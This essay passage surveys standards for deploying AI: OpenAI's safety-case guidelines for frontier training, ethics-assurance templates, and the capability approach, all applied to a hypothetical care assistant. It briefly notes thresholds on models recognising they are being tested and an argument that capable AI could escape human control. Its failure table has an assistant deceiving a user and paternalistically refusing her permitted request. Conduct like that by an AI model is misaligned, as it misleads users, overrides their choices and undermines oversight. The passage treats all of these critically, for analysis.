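On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by rewarding it for good results. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI calls these "an aspirational north star". It attributes the difficulty of matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power to "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Engineers assessing a new airliner can rely on decades of experience with similar aircraft, but an AI developer has less reason to trust its experience with an earlier model, because a more capable one may behave in ways the developer has never seen.

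The September guidelines are narrower than their title might suggest, since they cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, according to the Indian Express. An argument that OpenAI can safely continue training a model is not a reason to let the public use it. OpenAI says the argument should be "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based", but that description does not specify how strong the evidence must be.

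Some of the guidelines could still stop a training run. They include "blocking thresholds" on how often a model recognises that it is being tested. According to thezvi, they also require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, as well as "pre-mortems" in which dissenters describe how the run might go wrong. Thezvi would also give the board and members of the technical staff a veto. He doubts that following the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and listing dangers worries him here as it did with Anthropic's eight pathways.

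By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The reviews it described then did cover internal and external deployment. At each stage, OpenAI considers whether its combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". This is sensible because more access creates more ways to do harm, but the wording sets no limit on harm and no required level of confidence. OpenAI can conclude that the protections are insufficient, as it did for GPT-6.1 Astra.

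The evidence for such a case will always be indirect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company can't put a model in every situation it might meet, so it relies on proxies. Alignment also might not be enough. InfoCom reports that when Altman and Brockman proposed common capability limits at the end of November, they argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. A safety case that relied only on alignment would therefore be missing a sub-claim.

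Altman and Brockman also think society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. In doing so, they concede that at least part of the standard must come from outside the company. But they leave open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Until these questions are settled, each developer will go on deciding for itself what "sufficient" means.

### Ethics assurance

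A safety case for the assistant could succeed even if Ruth ended up worse off. Suppose the council pays for the assistant by cutting her home visits from seven a week to three. Her tablets are no more dangerous than before, but she has lost four conversations a week.

In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli, John McDermid and colleagues widen the top claim from safety to ethical acceptability. Their template, PRAISE, adapts the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard in medical ethics. The argument has roughly this form:

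1. Using the system brings benefits.
2. The risks of harm that remain are tolerable.
3. The constraints on people's autonomy are tolerable.
4. The benefits, risks and constraints fall equitably on the people affected.

Therefore, using the system for this purpose in this setting is ethically acceptable.

The first three premises correspond to the principles of beneficence, non-maleficence and respect for autonomy, and the fourth to justice. Transparency has a supporting role, because nobody can check the premises without knowing how the system works and who made the choices behind it.

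The first premise is easy for the council to support, because the assistant saves money, reminds people to take their tablets and reassures relatives. The fourth is harder, because taxpayers and Ruth's daughter get much of the benefit while Ruth loses company. The council can't hide that loss by adding everyone's gains together, which makes this approach better than a single total.

Decision-makers therefore make the main trade-offs between the principles in the fourth premise. They already make others when they judge a risk or a constraint "tolerable", since people usually tolerate one for the sake of some benefit. One councillor may think that fewer missed tablets make up for four lost visits, and another may not. Under PRAISE, they can record the disagreement and must give a reason for whatever they decide, but they can't tell from the word "equitable" which of them is right.

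PRAISE improves on an ordinary safety case by stating a moral standard of its own. The argument for that standard is that people with different moral theories tend to accept all four of its principles. This is a good reason to start from the principles, but it doesn't justify any particular balance between them. The template can also lead to a refusal, because a council that can't support the fourth premise isn't justified in drawing the conclusion. Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with a hypothetical robo-taxi service in a city centre. The example shows how to fill in the template, but not how often real cases would end in refusal, because a hypothetical operator has no money at stake and no reason to slant its answers.

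Habli, McDermid and colleagues later made PRAISE part of a larger structure in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument is balanced because it considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity. It is integrated because it connects the ethical claims to engineering arguments about the whole system and its machine-learning components. It is grounded because it draws on established safety practice, such as demanding more evidence where the risk is greater. Habli and colleagues intend it for narrow tools as well as systems built on frontier models.

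The most useful addition is the connection between ethics and engineering. If the council claims that the assistant respects Ruth's privacy, somebody has to trace that claim to a specific property of the software, such as how long it stores recordings, and test that property. An engineer who later changes the storage period can see which ethical claim the change puts at risk. Storing recordings for longer might help the supplier find dangerous mistakes but would intrude further on Ruth's life. Tracing both effects doesn't determine how long is right, so people still have to judge how to balance them.

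### Human capability as an account of benefit

To claim that the assistant benefits Ruth, the council needs an account of what a benefit is. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach judges how well someone's life is going by what they are really free to do and be. Asking Ruth whether she is satisfied could mislead the council, because she may have got used to never going out. Counting the equipment the council gives her could also mislead, since a speaker is of little use to someone who can't hear it.

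Sen gave the idea a formal statement in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), which in simplified form is:

Q = { f(x) : x ∈ X, f ∈ F }

X contains the bundles of resources a person can get. F contains the ways she can use them, given her health, home and surroundings. Each f(x) is a possible life, made up of things she does and is, which Sen calls functionings. Q, her capability set, contains all the lives open to her.

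The table gives Ruth's capability set, reduced to a few options, under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Lives open to Ruth |
|---|---|
| No assistant | A care home with reliable medication; or her own home, free to go out, with unreliable medication |
| An assistant she controls | Both of those; or her own home, free to go out, with reliable medication |
| A compulsory assistant that locks the front door | A care home with reliable medication; or her own home, unable to go out alone, with reliable medication |

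The assistant Ruth controls gives her a new option and removes none, so the council can call it a benefit without weighing gains against losses. The compulsory one also gives her a new option but takes away one she had. If she happens to stay in all day, her day is much the same with either assistant, and a study of outcomes might find no difference. On the capability approach there is a large difference, because with the compulsory one she couldn't have gone out.

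### Assistance and its failures

Alex John London and Hoda Heidari apply the approach to AI in *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023). They give two conditions that an AI system must meet to interact with people in morally permissible ways, and two more that are sufficient for it to benefit them meaningfully. In outline, a system benefits someone when it makes her better able to advance her own life plans and well-being while upholding her fundamental rights. They contrast this ideal with several ways of falling short of it, and the same assistant could be involved in all of them.

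| Relationship | What happens to Ruth |
|---|---|
| Assistance | The assistant reminds her about her tablets at times she chose, and she can switch it off |
| Unjustified paternalism | It refuses to order wine for her own good, although she understands the risk |
| Coercion | The council threatens to end her remaining visits unless she keeps it on |
| Deception | It tells her that it was lonely while she was out |
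| Exploitation | The supplier uses her isolation to sell her an expensive subscription |
| Domination | The supplier can change what it reports to her daughter whenever it likes, and she has no way to object |

Other methods can easily miss two of these failures. Refusing to order the wine might well improve Ruth's health, so a net-benefit calculation that counted only health would record unjustified paternalism as a gain. Domination can exist even if the supplier never changes the reports. Testing the assistant's behaviour wouldn't reveal it, because it comes from the contract, which gives the supplier unchecked power over Ruth. The council could fix this by requiring her consent to any change.

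Some interventions against a person's wishes are justified. If Ruth asks for her tablets again because she has forgotten taking them, the assistant should probably refuse and call somebody. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 offers a usable distinction from English law. Under the Act, an adult who can understand and weigh the relevant information may make her own decision, and nobody may treat her as incapable merely because the decision is unwise. The wine is therefore Ruth's choice, but the second dose may not be, because she doesn't remember the first. An assistant may be very bad at telling such cases apart, which is a reason to leave the hard ones to a person who knows her.

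Emanuele Ratti and Mark Graves develop the approach for auditing in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), with medical AI as their main example. They argue that it clarifies a tool's ethical stakes and gives designers practical guidance. An auditor following them could ask which capabilities each function of the assistant expands or reduces, and for whom. The reminders support Ruth's health. The automatic calls to her daughter may support their relationship or reduce Ruth's control over it, depending on who decides when the assistant calls. The same speaker does less for a deaf neighbour, and an average over all 1,000 users would hide what he misses.

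London and Heidari's account comes closer to a deployment standard than Ratti and Graves's audit. An auditor who has listed gains and losses in capability may still need a rule for comparing them. London and Heidari set necessary conditions that rule out some systems whatever else they achieve, so the council would have to reject a coercive assistant, even one that prevented many overdoses. Their reason is that coercion undermines the freedom that a benefit is supposed to increase.

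### Who chooses the list

People have countless capabilities, and the council can't examine them all. Nussbaum proposes ten that every society should guarantee up to a threshold, including bodily health, affiliation with other people, play, and control over one's environment. Sen declines to endorse a fixed list because he thinks public discussion should settle which capabilities matter in a particular setting.

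A fixed list is harder to manipulate. A council that had just cut home visits might be tempted to leave out affiliation, and a supplier would naturally choose the capabilities that its product improves. But Ruth may reasonably ask why a philosopher's list should apply to a device in her living room. The best answer is that she should decide which capabilities count most for a device that affects mainly her. This fits London and Heidari's emphasis on people's own life plans. The council still needs a common list to divide one budget among 1,000 people, and a supplier lacks the authority to choose it.

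### Measuring options that nobody takes

A researcher can observe whether Ruth went out, but not whether she could have, so one solution is to ask her. Health economists including Joanna Coast developed ICECAP-O, a questionnaire about older people's capabilities, which covers attachment, security, role, enjoyment and control. For each, the person picks one of four statements. Those for control range from being able to be completely independent to being unable to be independent at all. The five answers form one of 4⁵ = 1,024 possible profiles. Weights derived from older people's choices turn each profile into a score between 0 (no capability) and 1 (full capability), so the council could compare scores before and after installing the assistant.

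The objection that nobody can measure capability is therefore too strong, although the measure has weaknesses. Ruth may report plenty of independence because she no longer expects to go out, and lowered expectations also made satisfaction unreliable. The questionnaire at least asks what she is able to do, but someone with memory loss may misjudge that too. The weights are also averages, so two women who give the same answers get the same score, even if one cares far more about seeing friends than about security and the other has the opposite priorities.

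A rigorous trial can leave out capability altogether. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes, comparing a robotic seal with the same seal switched off and with usual care. The working seal held people's attention better than the switched-off one. On video, residents with the working seal were less agitated than those receiving usual care, but agitation scores on a standard questionnaire didn't differ between the groups. The switched-off seal was an excellent comparator because it separated the effect of the robotics from the effect of having something soft to hold. But measuring mood and attention doesn't show whether the residents had more choices, or whether the homes would use the seal as an excuse for fewer visits.

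### When capabilities conflict

The compulsory assistant gives Ruth reliable medication at home and takes away her freedom to go out. Her old and new capability sets each include something the other lacks, so the formal definition doesn't determine which is better. Nussbaum holds that pushing somebody below the threshold for any central capability wrongs her, even if every available choice would push her below one. This explains why the council might owe Ruth an apology or more visits, but it doesn't determine whether the council should install the lock.

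Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit suggest a partial answer in *Disadvantage* (2007). They call a functioning fertile if it tends to secure others, and a disadvantage corrosive if it tends to cause others. Going out may be fertile for Ruth, because that is how she sees her friends, gets exercise and buys her own food. If so, the lock would damage several capabilities to protect one, and the council would have a good reason to look for a safer way to let her out. Whether going out is fertile for people in her position is an empirical question, and answering it may resolve many conflicts without a general ranking of health against freedom.

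Capability is a better account of what people gain and lose than money or satisfaction, but it doesn't settle how to divide gains and losses between people. When only Ruth's own capabilities are at stake and she understands the choice, she should usually make it. But the council may also have to choose between reminders for 1,000 people and daily visits for 100, and it can't decide that by looking at Ruth's life plans.

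### Whether to use a model at all

Capability audits and safety cases normally start with a system that somebody already wants to use. The validity protocol that Coston and colleagues proposed in 2022, as an alternative to "deploy by default" checklists, starts earlier, with questions about whether the predictive task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. These questions come from validity theory, which social scientists use to judge whether a test or experiment supports the conclusion drawn from it.

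Suppose the supplier offers the council an extra feature, trained on hospital records, that predicts which users will have a fall so that the council can arrange more visits for them. Under the protocol, the council would ask whether a hospital admission is a good proxy for a fall (construct validity), whether the records misrepresent the people in them (internal validity), and whether patterns in the records will hold for the council's users (external validity).

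Suppose that 1,000 older people live with relatives and 1,000 live alone, and that each group has 200 falls a year. Relatives call an ambulance after 150 of the falls in the first group, but people who live alone reach hospital after only 50 of theirs. Hospital records would show three times as many falls among people who live with relatives. A model trained on those records would predict a lower risk of falling for people who live alone, and it would direct visits away from people like Ruth. Testing the model on more hospital records wouldn't expose the mistake, because they would be missing the same falls.

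The council could reject the feature for this reason alone, before it weighs any benefits or chooses a limit on risk, and this is the protocol's great strength. The protocol requires a model to predict what the decision depends on, for the people to whom the council will apply it, because a model that fails to do this can't be relied on to deliver the benefit that is supposed to justify using it.

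Passing is a much weaker result, because a perfectly valid predictor of falls could help the council send visitors to the right homes or press people into care homes against their will. Validity also comes in degrees, and the questions don't include a cut-off. If ambulance calls missed only 5% of falls, the council would still have to judge whether that was good enough.

Anna Kawakami, Coston and colleagues designed *The Situate AI Guidebook* (2024) with staff from four public agencies and members of three community advocacy groups in the United States. It gives agencies a related, more practical set of questions to work through while they are still deciding whether to pursue an AI project. The questions cover the project's goals, its social and legal setting, the limits of the data, and the agency's ability to govern the system. The collaboration is good evidence that agencies can see a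 use for such questions. To find out whether the questions change decisions, a researcher would have to compare how many proposals agencies abandon after working through them with how many similar agencies abandon without the guidebook.
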